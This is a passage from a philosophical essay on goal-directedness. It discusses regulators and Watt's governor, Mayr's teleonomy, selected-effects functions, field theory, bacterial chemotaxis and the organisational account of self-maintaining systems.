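Set points do help explain how a system can fail. In a fever, the body's set point rises. *The Things We Do* notes that people at the start of a fever feel cold and may shiver even though they are already warmer than normal. In heatstroke, the body gets hot while its set point stays the same. Body temperature may be the same in both cases, but only in heatstroke is the body failing to hold its set point. Comparing a system with its set point gives us a standard of failure that doesn't refer to what is good for anyone. That standard doesn't cover Bedau's diseased kidneys if the disease has shifted the set point.

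Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that a goal needs some description of the wanted state as well as persistence. In *Intentions*, he contrasts a rolling ball with a machine that contains such a description and acts until the description is true. But he adds that physicists can also predict the ball's motion by treating it as a machine whose goal is to reduce its own energy. He concludes that it is futile to ask which of them "really" wants something. However, the two descriptions of the ball differ only in wording, whereas the cruise control has a wire that carries the target signal, and one can change the voltage on it.

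### Does a regulator need a model?

A famous theorem seems to show that a regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, which would be a deeper difference than a wire. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system and a regulator whose states together determine an outcome. They call regulation successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy.

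Suppose the load on an engine is light, medium or heavy, and the regulator picks a valve setting. If it sometimes meets a heavy load with a setting that gives 60 turns a minute and sometimes with one that gives 55, it could reduce the variation by always using the setting that gives whichever speed is already more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one speed for each load. If several settings give that speed for a given load, the regulator can drop all but one without doing worse. The simplest optimal regulator thus has exactly one setting for each load, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions a model.

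The theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators may do equally well without being models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". The model is only a rule that assigns an action to each state, so if the load made no difference to the speed, a valve stuck in one position would count as a model. An outcome can also have low entropy without being the right one, so a regulator that always held the engine at a ruinous speed would count as perfect. A comment on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck in the paper and worked out his own guess at what it was meant to prove.

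In that post, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2021) proposes a stronger theorem. His regulator receives incomplete information about the system and has to store what it will need before it receives one of many possible goals. If the goals are varied enough and the memory is no bigger than necessary, the memory has to preserve how probable each state of the system is, and so can reasonably be called a model. But Watt's governor serves one goal and responds directly to the engine's current speed, so the stronger theorem gives no reason to expect a model inside it.

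Conant and Ashby called regulation by error, the method a governor uses, "primitive" because something has to go wrong before the regulator can act. Even an integral controller only removes an error after it has occurred. They say a cow does better, because when cold air blows over its skin, its nervous system reacts before its blood has cooled, and the temperature in its brain rises.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, rework the idea to cover every regulator, including those that act on errors. An observer first chooses which joint states of the agent and its environment are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if some set of acceptable joint states is one that the pair never leaves once inside. The observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that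 set. When the governor's balls are high, for example, the attributed belief is that the engine is running at one of the speeds that can occur with the balls high. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently as new signals arrive, like those of a reasoner who rules out what the signals exclude, and who may forget things but never draws a wrong conclusion.

So every good regulator has a model in this sense, but the model may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore one belief that never changes. A detective, who eliminates suspects as the evidence comes in, is at the other extreme. The bowl is like the doorstop. If we treat it as the agent and the marble as its environment, its only belief is that the marble is somewhere in the bowl.

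Requiring a nontrivial model would not exclude the marble, because the observer also chooses where the agent ends and the environment begins. The observer can treat the marble's speed as the agent and its position as the environment. A marble with limited energy can move fast only near the bottom, so a high speed corresponds to a belief that the marble is close to the centre, and a low speed to a vaguer belief. These beliefs update consistently as the marble rolls. Virgo and colleagues would accept this result, since they hold that beliefs and goals belong as much to the observer as to the system, but it means we cannot use their theorem to determine which systems have goals.

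The philosopher Tim van Gelder took the opposite view, that the governor contains no representations. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), he contrasted it with an imaginary computer that measures the engine's speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's device does the same job without these steps. Van Gelder argued that the angle of its arms doesn't represent the speed, because the arms take time to respond and so the two match only when the engine is running steadily. The arms and the speed also continuously affect each other. He thought equations describe this mutual influence better than the idea of representation does, and suggested that much of cognition might work the same way.

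William Bechtel, another philosopher, replied that the arms do represent the speed, because the valve uses their position in place of the speed. The small motor on the spindle supports his view, since it makes the arms rise as they would if the engine were too fast, and the valve closes in response. Something that can indicate the wrong speed, with predictable results, is at least a simple representation of the speed. The delay that van Gelder mentions doesn't count against this, since an old photograph still represents its subject.

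But the arms represent only the engine's actual speed. No part of the governor represents the target speed, and Okasha proposed that goal-directed processes share an inner state that represents the *end*. The cruise control has such a state in its second signal. By Okasha's test, it would more plausibly have a goal than the governor, though the two machines do the same job.

Even so, neither device can switch to another method when its usual one is blocked, as Romeo can. If the throttle valve jams, the governor's balls rise and press on the lever for as long as the engine runs too fast. A cruise control with a stuck throttle also keeps sending its error signal, and it doesn't apply the brakes unless an engineer has connected them.

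## A falling stone and a nesting turtle: programs and selection

Engineers readily called torpedoes goal-directed, but biologists were more hesitant to say the same of animals. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh wrote that for a while his colleagues would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them. They thought the second sentence implied that a future event, the laying of the eggs, caused the turtle to come ashore. Pittendrigh disagreed, because biologists can describe behaviour as directed at an end without saying that the end causes it. He suggested calling end-directed systems "teleonomic", so that biologists could keep describing them this way without accepting what he believed was Aristotle's theory of their causes.

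Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, points out that Aristotle held no such theory, and that the psychologist Floyd Allport had already used the word in 1937. Allport wanted to describe people by what they habitually try to do rather than by inner traits that supposedly make them do it. Hennig thinks that separating description from explanation was the valuable part of both proposals, since biologists have to identify a phenomenon before they can explain it. But description alone does not separate the turtle from a stone because, Hennig argues, we can hardly describe any process without mentioning an end. Even "it is falling over" refers to a state, lying on the ground, that the thing has not reached yet. Anyone who wants to exclude the stone has to say something about causes.

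### Mayr's division

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr did so by dividing up the processes called teleological. Mayr (1974), in *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis*, called a process *teleomatic* if it reaches its end state only because of natural laws. A stone falls until it hits the ground, and hot iron cools until it reaches the temperature of its surroundings. A process is *teleonomic* if a program directs it. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, which restates the division and answers critics, defines a program as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it toward a goal. The program is material and exists before the process starts. The turtle's program existed before the turtle left the sea, so nothing in the future has to cause its behavior.

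Some of these programs are in DNA. Others, which Mayr calls somatic, are in structures the genes helped to build, such as the part of a turkey's nervous system that runs its courtship display. A program can also be open, meaning that experience fills in part of it. A gosling inherits a tendency to follow a parent but learns which animal to follow. Sea turtles probably have an open program too. They tend to nest near where they hatched, and many biologists think hatchlings learn that coast's magnetic field.

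Mayr argued that the essence of goal-seeking is the mechanism that starts the behaviour, and that feedback only makes the behaviour more accurate. By this criterion, neither the marble nor the stone seeks a goal, but machines are harder to classify. Mayr at first included human artifacts, even loaded dice. He later called artifacts mere analogues, understandably, since a loaded die comes to rest with its heavy side down for the same reason that a marble comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl. But he also says that the programs of computers and organisms are strictly equivalent, and that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition, so he has no good reason to exclude a torpedo with a computer on board.

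### What counts as a program?

Nagel objected that one could just as well say that uranium has a program for radioactive decay, and the philosopher Eve-Marie Engels said the same about a stone and falling. Mayr replied that predictability does not make something a program. He asked whether a falling stone that kills somebody was programmed to kill. This is a poor reply, because Engels could say that the stone's program was only to fall. Similarly, if a turtle crushes a beetle on its way up the beach, nobody would infer that the turtle has no program for nesting.

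His better reply is that properties shared by every sample of a substance are not a program. All uranium decays by the same laws, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique. Stars are a harder case because they differ in composition, and for a given mass, a star's composition determines the structure it settles into. The composition is therefore prearranged, varies from star to star and controls the outcome.

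Mayr does not discuss stars, but his account suggests a reasonable answer. A star's composition is just how much of each element it contains, whereas in DNA the order of the parts matters. If someone took a turtle's DNA apart and rejoined the pieces at random, its composition would be the same, but no turtle could grow from it. The order matters because the cell has machinery that translates it. Three neighbouring units of DNA usually specify one amino acid, a building block of proteins, and a few organisms translate some of these triplets differently from the rest. Changing the machinery could therefore change what a stretch of DNA does, even if the DNA stayed the same. Nothing in a star corresponds to this machinery. The machinery is more like the belt on Watt's governor, which someone can alter without changing the parts it connects.

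Nagel's other main counterexample was the knee jerk. Inherited wiring makes the leg kick, yet the kick does not seem to have a goal. Mayr answers that some reflexes do have aims, such as closing the eyelid when something approaches the eye, while the knee jerk is an irrelevant by-product of certain nerves. (Physiologists now think that the reflex behind it helps to keep a standing leg from buckling, but there are surely other by-products.) This answer undermines his definition, because if both reflexes come from inherited wiring and only one has a goal, the wiring does not explain the difference. The definition separates the two reflexes only because it includes the word "goal".

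A more radical criticism comes from followers of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce proposed the word "finious" for physical processes that tend toward a final state, such as the spreading of a gas through a room. He thought these processes were teleological in a weak sense, because they can reach the same end in many ways and do not run backward. Menno Hulswit (1996), in *Teleology: A Peircean Critique of Ernst Mayr's Theory*, uses Peirce's ideas to attack each of Mayr's contrasts. Mayr says that teleomatic processes are automatic, but he also calls teleonomic ones "strictly causal and mechanistic". Mayr says that teleomatic processes stop when a potential runs out, but so does an athlete who has run as fast as possible. If the words "coded or prearranged information", whose meaning is unclear, are deleted from Mayr's definition of a program, the law of gravity fits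 the rest.

The first two points are right, and defenders of Mayr should give up those contrasts. The third is weaker, because the deleted words are the ones that exclude gravity. Gravity is not part of the stone, and no one can remove or replace it the way geneticists routinely remove or replace DNA in flies and mice. Hulswit also objects that a program cannot be something material, since different materials can carry the same information. That is true of the information in general, but the copy inside a particular turtle is material and exists before the turtle comes ashore.

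The biology causes more trouble for the idea of a genetic program. Okasha argues that the genome is not a fixed set of instructions, because gene activity often depends on triggers from the environment, so he calls the genetic program "at best a metaphor". The sex of a sea turtle, for example, depends on the temperature of the sand around the egg, with warmer nests producing more females. Calling the program "open" allows for this, but the program is also supposed to initiate the process, and here the temperature of the sand seems to do that as much as the DNA does.

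### What selection adds

The two reflexes differ in their history. Animals have the eyelid reflex because it protected their ancestors' eyes, whereas a by-product of the nervous system is not there because of anything it did. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright made this kind of history central to teleology. He held that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Later philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explained the "because" by natural selection. On this *selected-effects* view, a trait's function is whatever it did in ancestors that led selection to favour it. Hearts pump blood and make thumping sounds, but only the pumping helped ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a function. This involves no backward causation, because today's hearts are explained by the effects of earlier hearts.

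The view excludes the stone, since the fall of earlier stones does not explain why any stone exists. It also covers Bedau's sick animal. The animal's kidneys count as failing because they no longer do what selection favoured kidneys for doing, and we can say so without deciding what is good for anyone.

Whether a turtle's flippers have the function of digging depends on which kind of history we require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* notes that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba would deny that digging in sand is a function of the flippers. They reserve "function" for uses that selection has shaped a trait to serve, and call other uses "exaptations". Another version of the entry separates function from natural design, which requires that selection has made a trait better at its job than the ancestral versions were. The nesting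 behaviour presumably has a function on any of these views.

A behavior's function can also differ from its goal, as one of Wright's own examples shows. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day. Experiments with lamps can show that they keep the light around them roughly constant, so Wright called that their goal. He thought the function was to keep their oxygen supply steady, while Okasha thinks that avoiding predators is more likely. Either way, the benefit comes from something that usually goes with a certain level of light. To predict what the plankton will do when someone switches on a lamp, we need to know that they respond to light, and studying the history of selection may lead us to focus on oxygen or predators instead.

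### Clay crystals and a turtle made by lightning

Bedau argued in 1991 that some things undergo selection without having goals. His example was clay crystals, which the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had proposed were the first things on Earth to evolve. As a crystal grows, each new layer can copy irregularities in the layer below, and when the crystal breaks, the pieces can seed new crystals with the same irregularities. Suppose one pattern makes clay sticky enough to dam small streams. The pools behind the dams dry out, and the wind carries the dust to other streams, where it seeds more of the same clay. Sticky clay then becomes more common because it dams streams. This process involves variation, inheritance and selection, but the clay does not seem to dam streams in order to spread. Bedau's explanation, as with the marble, was that the clay does not benefit from spreading.

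Real crystals may not be able to do this. When the chemist Bart Kahr and colleagues grew new crystals from pieces of flawed ones, the new crystals inherited the flaws but also developed so many others that the copying was too unreliable for evolution. But the argument requires only that clay of this kind be possible.

A defender of selected effects could accept that damming streams is a function of the clay. This is less strange than saying that the clay has a goal. We can deny that it has one for a simpler reason than value, which is that nothing about the clay makes it repair the dam if it breaks. We could then require a goal to be a selected effect that a system also reaches with persistence and plasticity. This would exclude the clay because it lacks persistence, and also the marble, which has no history of selection.

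But this only postpones the problem. Suppose that water rushing through a breach in a dam drops its sticky clay in the gap and seals it, and that clays with this property spread fastest. This clay has the history and the persistence, yet most people would hesitate to say that it is trying to keep the dam up. It has no sensor that we could cover or feed false readings, so it fails the test that the governor passes.

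Selection may not be enough for a goal, and the example of lightning assembling a weapon can be adapted to test whether it is necessary. In the best-known case of this kind, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and produces an exact copy of Davidson. A similar strike could produce a turtle that climbs the beach, starts to dig, and, when it hits a root, moves a few metres and digs again. This turtle has no ancestors, so on the selected-effects view its flippers have no function and its digging has no goal. Mayr's definition handles the case better if, as he says, a program's origin is irrelevant. But elsewhere in the same essay he says that each program results from natural selection, which would also exclude the lightning turtle.

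Defenders often reply that a theory of real organisms need not cover accidents that never happen, which is fair, but mutations do happen. Suppose a mutation changes a bacterium's sensors so that it swims toward a harmless dye its ancestors ignored, and returns whenever the current carries it off. No ancestor ever gained anything by swimming toward the dye. Defenders can say that the bacterium is really looking for food and doing it badly, and this correctly explains why it has sensors at all. But to predict where it will go next, we should say that it is heading for the dye.

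McShea points out on his web page on teleology that selection explains where goal-directed systems came from but does not steer a bacterium while it swims. Some philosophers therefore explain goal-directedness by the work an organism does now to maintain itself rather than by past selection, while McShea looks for the explanation outside the organism.

### Stones and turtles in fields

In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) argue that a goal-directed thing is always inside a larger structure, a field, that directs it. Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea call their view *field theory*. The Earth's magnetic field directs a turtle to its home beach, the noise of a ship directs a torpedo, and a chemical gradient directs a cell in an embryo. The field extends over the whole region, so it can direct the thing from wherever it starts (plasticity) and redirect it from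 wherever it strays (persistence). A field can also be solid, like the sloping bank that sends rain down into a lake. On this view, the marble, guided by gravity and the bowl, therefore has a goal too, though only to the smallest degree.

Babcock and McShea support this with experiments on dung beetles. A beetle that has made a ball of dung rolls it away from the pile in a straight line, before another beetle can steal it. At night it can steer by the Milky Way. Beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight lines, but beetles lost their way when researchers fitted them with small shields that hid the sky. Someone who studied only the parts inside a beetle would therefore miss what it steers by.

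Flatworms, which can regrow lost parts, are another example. The biologist Michael Levin found that after cutting off a worm's head and tail, experimenters could alter the electrical state of the remaining piece so that it grew a head at each end. When they cut these worms again, two heads grew back, although the genes had not changed. This is strong evidence against the idea that DNA alone holds the body plan, but weaker evidence against Mayr. He could have called the electrical pattern a somatic program, because it exists before the regrowth, controls how it turns out and can be altered separately from the genes.

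The theory depends on whether the magnetic field directs a turtle in the same sense that gravity directs a stone. Unlike gravity, which pulls the stone down, the magnetic field does not pull the turtle anywhere. The biologist Kenneth Lohmann and colleagues put hatchling loggerhead turtles in a tank surrounded by electric coils and reproduced the magnetic fields of distant parts of the Atlantic. The hatchlings swam in directions that would have kept them on their migration route if they had been in those places. An experimenter can therefore give a turtle false information about its position, just as one can give the governor a false speed reading.

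Babcock and McShea accept that mechanisms inside the turtle are crucial, but they hold that the field is its only source of information about the way to the beach. This cannot be quite right. If two turtles from different beaches meet in the open sea, they are in the same field but should swim in different directions. The field can indicate where they are, but the difference between their destinations has to come from the turtles. Similarly, the beetles leave the same pile under the same stars and roll their dung in different directions, whereas two stones dropped at the same place fall the same way. The theory is right that the turtle needs something outside itself to steer by, but the clearest difference between the turtle and the stone is internal.

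### Measuring the difference

If stones and turtles differ only in degree, it should be possible to measure the degree. Lee and McShea's scores for persistence and plasticity were an attempt to do this, and a simple model shows how the two are related. Suppose something moves along a line one step at a time, and each step takes it toward its goal with probability p. For an aimless wanderer p is 0.5, so the excess over 0.5 measures persistence. Starting d steps from the goal, it needs on average

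d/(2p − 1)

steps to get there. If p is 0.6, each extra step of distance adds five steps to the journey. If p is 0.75 it adds two, and if p is 1 it adds one, which is the best possible plasticity. For an aimless wanderer, the average is infinite.

*E. coli* bacteria swim for about a second, tumble, and then swim off in a roughly random direction. They find food because they swim somewhat longer before tumbling when conditions are improving. Their p is therefore much less than 1, while a stone dropped down a well has a p of exactly 1, so by this measure the stone is more goal-directed than the bacterium.

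Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, ranks them in the opposite order. A falling rock has almost no goal-directedness, a ball in a bowl has slightly more, a torpedo has much more, and human behaviour and the growth of embryos have a very high degree. Babcock's rule of thumb is that the degree depends on how far something can stray from its path and still return. This is sensible, since recovering from a large detour is more impressive than never leaving the path. Lee and McShea's scores, however, go down when something strays. The two approaches do not directly contradict each other, because Lee and McShea score only agreed cases of goal-directedness. For the same reason, their scores cannot show that the stone and the turtle belong on one scale.

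Whether a system has persistence can also depend on which goal we assign to it. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, say that a thrown ball lacks persistence because it does not return to its original path after a gust of wind. A falling stone does not return to its path either, so it has persistence only if its goal is the ground rather than a particular spot on the ground, and nothing in the stone determines which of these is its goal. We could test whether a homing turtle's goal is a particular beach, for example by moving it to another beach and seeing whether it stays.

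### Goals everywhere

Even without a scale, Babcock thinks we should accept that lifeless things have goals and functions. One reason is that philosophers have repeatedly tried and failed to exclude them. Another is the history that had already troubled Nagel. Aristotle explained falling rocks by their nature, and they stopped looking purposeful only after Newton. Babcock adds that a bacterium would remain just as goal-directed if scientists discovered a law that predicted its search for food almost perfectly.

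Samengo's account of dogs faced the same objection. It is a good objection, but it gives less support to the idea that a rock has a goal. The bacterium keeps its goal after the discovery because we assumed it had one to begin with. Someone who thinks Aristotle was wrong about rocks has no reason to assume that rocks have goals.

Babcock's main example is the history of minerals. The mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the dust from which planets form contains only about a dozen kinds of mineral, while the Earth now has more than 4,000, many of which formed because living things changed the air and water. Babcock uses field theory to argue that this process is teleological, and a revised selected-effects theory to argue that minerals have functions. The revision starts from the philosopher Justin Garson's account, in which a trait can also gain a function by helping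 its bearer last longer than others, even without reproduction. Lifeless things could also meet that condition. Beach sand, for example, is often mostly quartz, because quartz resists weathering and softer minerals wear away. If lasting longer is enough, the hardness of quartz has the function of keeping quartz on the beach.

An obvious objection, which Nagel raised, is that a concept that applies to nearly everything is useless. Babcock and McShea reply that the concept of a field is no more permissive than that of a mechanism, which scientists find very useful. Mass also applies to everything around us, but it is useful because we have an agreed way to compare masses and because the results predict what things will do. Field theory has no agreed way to compare goals. It also counts families, advertising and a person's own wants as fields. If Romeo's wish to see Juliet is a field that directs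 him, then fields account both for Romeo going over the wall and for the filings staying pressed against the card, and we still need some other way to explain why only Romeo gets past the obstacle.

### What teleonomy still adds

McShea and Babcock consider "teleonomy" a cosmetic change that fools nobody, and prefer "teleology". Okasha's doubt about whether goal-directed processes have anything in common applies to both words. Learning how a tadpole becomes a frog, for example, does not help us understand how a salmon finds its native stream. His own candidate for a common cause is an inner representation of the end. This keeps Mayr's idea that the cause is inside the system but drops the genetic program.

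Okasha also finds a use for goals in evolutionary biology that does not depend on such a representation. Unlike a function, which belongs to a single trait, a goal belongs to the whole animal. When we say that the turtle is trying to get its eggs safely above the tide, we treat its swimming, digging and choice of beach as means to one end. He calls this *unity of purpose*. It requires that an organism's traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its own reproductive success.

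Organisms do not always meet this requirement. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry a version of the X chromosome that prevents them from making sperm with a Y chromosome. This leaves the fly with far less sperm but helps the X chromosome spread. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. As Okasha says, a biologist who treats the fly or the ant as a fully unified agent will misunderstand its behavior. Most organisms are far more unified than this, so describing them as agents with goals captures a real pattern that a list of functions would miss. But the pattern concerns how a turtle's traits evolved, and a turtle could have it whether or not it would find a way around a log on the beach.

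## A flame and a bacterium: self-maintenance

Some philosophers and biologists think that goals begin with systems that have to keep working in order to exist. A turtle has to eat to survive, for example, while a stone persists without doing anything. A candle flame may be the simplest such system. Its heat melts wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and burns. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air from below, which keeps the flame going. A typical candle burns about a tenth of a gram of wax a minute and gives off roughly 75 watts. The flame quickly regains its shape after a light puff of air, but a harder puff carries heat away faster than burning wax can replace it, and the candle goes out.

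The lit candle therefore has a basin of attraction with an edge, as the marble does. But the marble stays at the bottom of the bowl without anything flowing through it, whereas the flame goes out as soon as the wax or the air runs out. A system that keeps its form only while energy or matter flows through it is *far from equilibrium*. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* presents the flame as philosopher Mark Bickhard's example of a self-maintaining process, one that helps produce the conditions it depends on. The flame does this only to a very limited extent compared with living things.

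### Energy as the missing condition

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Francis Heylighen interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. He argues that persistence, plasticity and negative feedback all follow from this, because the system automatically compensates for any perturbation that leaves it inside the attractor's basin. The definition excludes the marble, the cooling coffee and the ice because they all end up in equilibrium. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) write in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* that Heylighen excludes equilibrium attractors because a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl does not match our intuitive idea of goal-directedness.

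By this definition, the flame has the goal of burning, and the Sun has a goal too, since it holds its core temperature only while fusion replaces the energy it radiates. Heylighen could accept both conclusions. A table-tennis ball hovering in the upward stream of a hair dryer is a harder case for the definition. The ball satisfies it, because it drifts back to the middle of the stream after a nudge and falls when someone switches the dryer off. Yet it seems no more goal-directed than the marble. The stream returns the ball to the middle just as the bowl returns the marble to the bottom, except that the stream needs electricity.

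The ball differs from the flame in that it does nothing to keep the dryer running. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* draws a similar distinction between a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it, and a goal-directed system, which has to choose its direction or appear to choose it. Whether a system appears to choose again depends on the observer, but the paper also looks for circular causation, in which the products of a process feed back into it, and we can check for that. The flame has it, because its heat makes vapour, which burns and makes more heat. So the flame still counts as goal-directed, and anyone who wants to exclude it needs a further condition.

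### How a bacterium climbs

A bacterium also has to keep burning fuel, but it can travel to find more. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims roughly ten times its length per second. Rotary motors in its surface rotate several long filaments. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a *run*. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles* for about a tenth of a second.

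A bacterium can reach food if its runs toward the food are only slightly longer than its runs away. Suppose, to simplify, that it swims either straight up or straight down a food gradient at 20 micrometres per second, and that upward runs last 1.2 seconds on average and downward runs 1 second. Each pair of runs then takes it 24 micrometres up and 20 down, a net climb of 4 micrometres every 2.2 seconds, or a millimetre in about nine minutes.

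The cell tells whether it is swimming up or down a gradient by comparing the present concentration with the recent past. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed this in 1972 with *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*. They suddenly mixed the bacteria into a solution containing more of the amino acid serine, which attracts them. The new concentration was the same everywhere, but the cells swam smoothly for up to several minutes, as if they were swimming up a gradient. After a sudden drop in serine, they tumbled almost constantly for a while. Later experiments found that *E. coli* in effect compares the average concentration over the past second with the average over the three seconds before that.

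The memory this requires consists of small chemical tags on the cell's receptors. Active receptors set off a signal that makes the motors reverse. An attractant makes the receptors less active, so the cell tumbles less. Meanwhile one enzyme adds tags, which make the receptors more active, at a steady rate r. Another removes them, but only from active receptors, at a rate ba, where a is the activity and b is a constant. If m is the number of tags, then

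dm/dt = r − ba.

The number of tags, m, stops changing only when a = r/b, whatever the concentration of attractant. After a sudden rise in attractant, the activity drops, tags build up, and the tumbling rate returns to its earlier level. This is integral control, with m as the accumulated correction. In 1999 Uri Alon and colleagues tested it by making cells produce up to about 50 times the usual amount of the tag-adding enzyme. The normal tumbling rate changed, as the formula predicts, but it still returned to its previous level after a dose of attractant.

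This controller steadies the rate of tumbling and has no target for the supply of food, so its set point is a poor candidate for the bacterium's goal. A bacterium in a uniformly rich solution tumbles about as often as one in a uniformly poor solution. The tags cancel out the background so that the cell can respond to the next change, and the cell climbs the gradient because the cancelling takes time. Nobody has found a part of this system that specifies how much sugar would be enough. If having a goal requires an inner representation of it, as Okasha proposed, a record of the last few seconds does not obviously qualify. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* calls it debatable whether a bacterium on a gradient represents even its surroundings.

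### Following the wrong sugar

In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler tested whether bacteria respond to the food value of chemicals or to the chemicals themselves. He dipped thin glass tubes of different chemicals into liquid full of *E. coli* and later counted the cells that had swum inside. Mutants that could not metabolize the sugar galactose still swam toward it. The bacteria also collected in tubes of D-fucose, which resembles galactose but which they cannot use as food, and they ignored glycerol, which they can live on. Other mutants could digest galactose but no longer swam toward it, although they still swam toward other attractants. Adler concluded that the cells detect the attractants themselves, not any benefit from consuming them.

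The mutants that ignored galactose are like a governor with its belt off, since their motors still work but one signal no longer reaches them. D-fucose is like a false speed reading. We can't give a flame a false signal in this way, because the burning itself responds to the gas, and any gas that keeps it going is fuel. So the bacterium has a separate sensor, like the governor's, which the flame and the marble lack.

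(*E. coli* also has a sensor called Aer that responds to the machinery by which the cell obtains energy. It helps the cell gather where that machinery runs well, which comes closer to following a benefit, but it too is a sensor that could give the wrong signal.)

### Parts that maintain one another

When we say that D-fucose *misleads* a bacterium, we judge the bacterium by a standard. Its receptors respond to fucose as they do to any molecule of that shape, so the mistake must be something else. Supporters of the *organisational account*, including the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, base the standard on the bacterium's continued existence. On this account, swimming toward fucose is a mistake because it does nothing to keep the bacterium alive.

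Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, explains the account in terms of processes and constraints. A process transforms matter or energy. A constraint channels a process without changing much itself. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and remains intact, although the cell must eventually replace it. A system has *closure of constraints* when each constraint depends on at least one other constraint in the system and at least one other depends on it. In a bacterium, the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting away, and enzymes make the fats in the membrane. Receptors and motors move the cell toward sugar, which supplies the energy to build them.

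A system of this kind exists partly because of what it does, so supporters think we can explain its activity by an end, namely its own existence. Mossio and Leonardo Bich sum this up in the slogan "biological systems are what they do". On this view, the function of each part is its contribution to keeping the whole going. A system needs no history of selection to have goals, so a turtle made by lightning would have them from its first minute. Kidneys that steadily hold the blood at 85 percent water are still failing if that makes the animal less able to keep itself alive.

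The account also distinguishes a flame from a cell. *A Matter of Time* points out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour, but that the norms governing their persistence have different origins. A cell rebuilds the structures that channel its own processes, whereas a flame slowly burns the wick it depends on and does not make a new one. Not everyone on the organisational side draws the line so firmly. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, notes that Mossio and Bich were somewhat reluctantly prepared to count structures like flames as a non-biological case of self-determination.

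A practical test in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* is to move a living thing to a random place in its normal environment and see whether it can maintain itself and reproduce. A free-living bacterium usually can. A gene can't, because it needs the copying machinery around it, and neither can a piece of lab-grown meat moved to a random spot in the laboratory. The article applies the test only to biology, and only to identify candidates for having goals. The restriction to biology matters because some fires could also pass. A candle flame moved off its wick goes out, but an ember that lands elsewhere in a dry forest can start another fire.

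The organisational account is least convincing about machines. A torpedo does nothing to rebuild itself, and it destroys itself if it succeeds. Supporters can say that the torpedo gets its goal from the people who made it, but then, as on Bedau's account, a torpedo assembled by lightning has no goal. So this answer to the equilibrium problem excludes the marble, but it also excludes guided machines unless someone has given them a goal.

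Explaining how an organism stays alive also doesn't explain which particular goal it is pursuing. Swimming toward sugar and turning away from acid both help a bacterium survive, but they are different pursuits. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, address this by treating particular goals as temporary attractors in an organism's behaviour, linked as means and ends to its overall maintenance. That would let us say what an animal is pursuing at a given moment. However, it works less well for a Pacific salmon swimming upstream to spawn, because the salmon will die within weeks. Supporters could also count the maintenance of the salmon's lineage, but then the system that maintains itself would be the lineage, while the individual salmon pursues the goal.

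### A ring of catalysts

García-Valdecasas argues that much simpler chemistry also produces itself. In *autocatalysis*, for example, molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. The ring makes more of its own members and can recover if it loses a few, yet it doesn't seem to be working toward anything.

García-Valdecasas directs this at *autopoiesis*, or self-production, the 1970s theory of life by the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela that partly gave rise to the organisational account. But the ring seems to have closure of constraints as well, since each catalyst depends on one of the others and supports another. Maturana and Varela's answer was that a cell makes its own boundary, while the ring needs somebody to provide a flask. García-Valdecasas finds this somewhat arbitrary, because Varela also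 said that the organisation of the processes matters, not the materials. I would find Maturana and Varela's answer more convincing if a boundary were harder to add.

Making a boundary is a process, so requiring a system to make one doesn't restrict what the system is made of. But a ring whose by-products happened to form a shell would meet this requirement, and it is not clear that the shell would give the ring a goal.

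Cuciniello's version of the account also requires the constraints to contribute in different but complementary ways, as a heart and lungs do. This might exclude the ring, but A, B and C already speed up different reactions, and the requirement doesn't specify how different the contributions must be.

García-Valdecasas argues that nothing benefits from the ring, because the new molecules of A are different from the old ones and "the set" is only an abstraction. But the same argument would apply to a bacterium, which also replaces its molecules, so it proves too much. If the bacterium remains the same individual throughout, it does so because of how its parts are related, and the ring's parts are related to one another too.

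### Where the standard comes from

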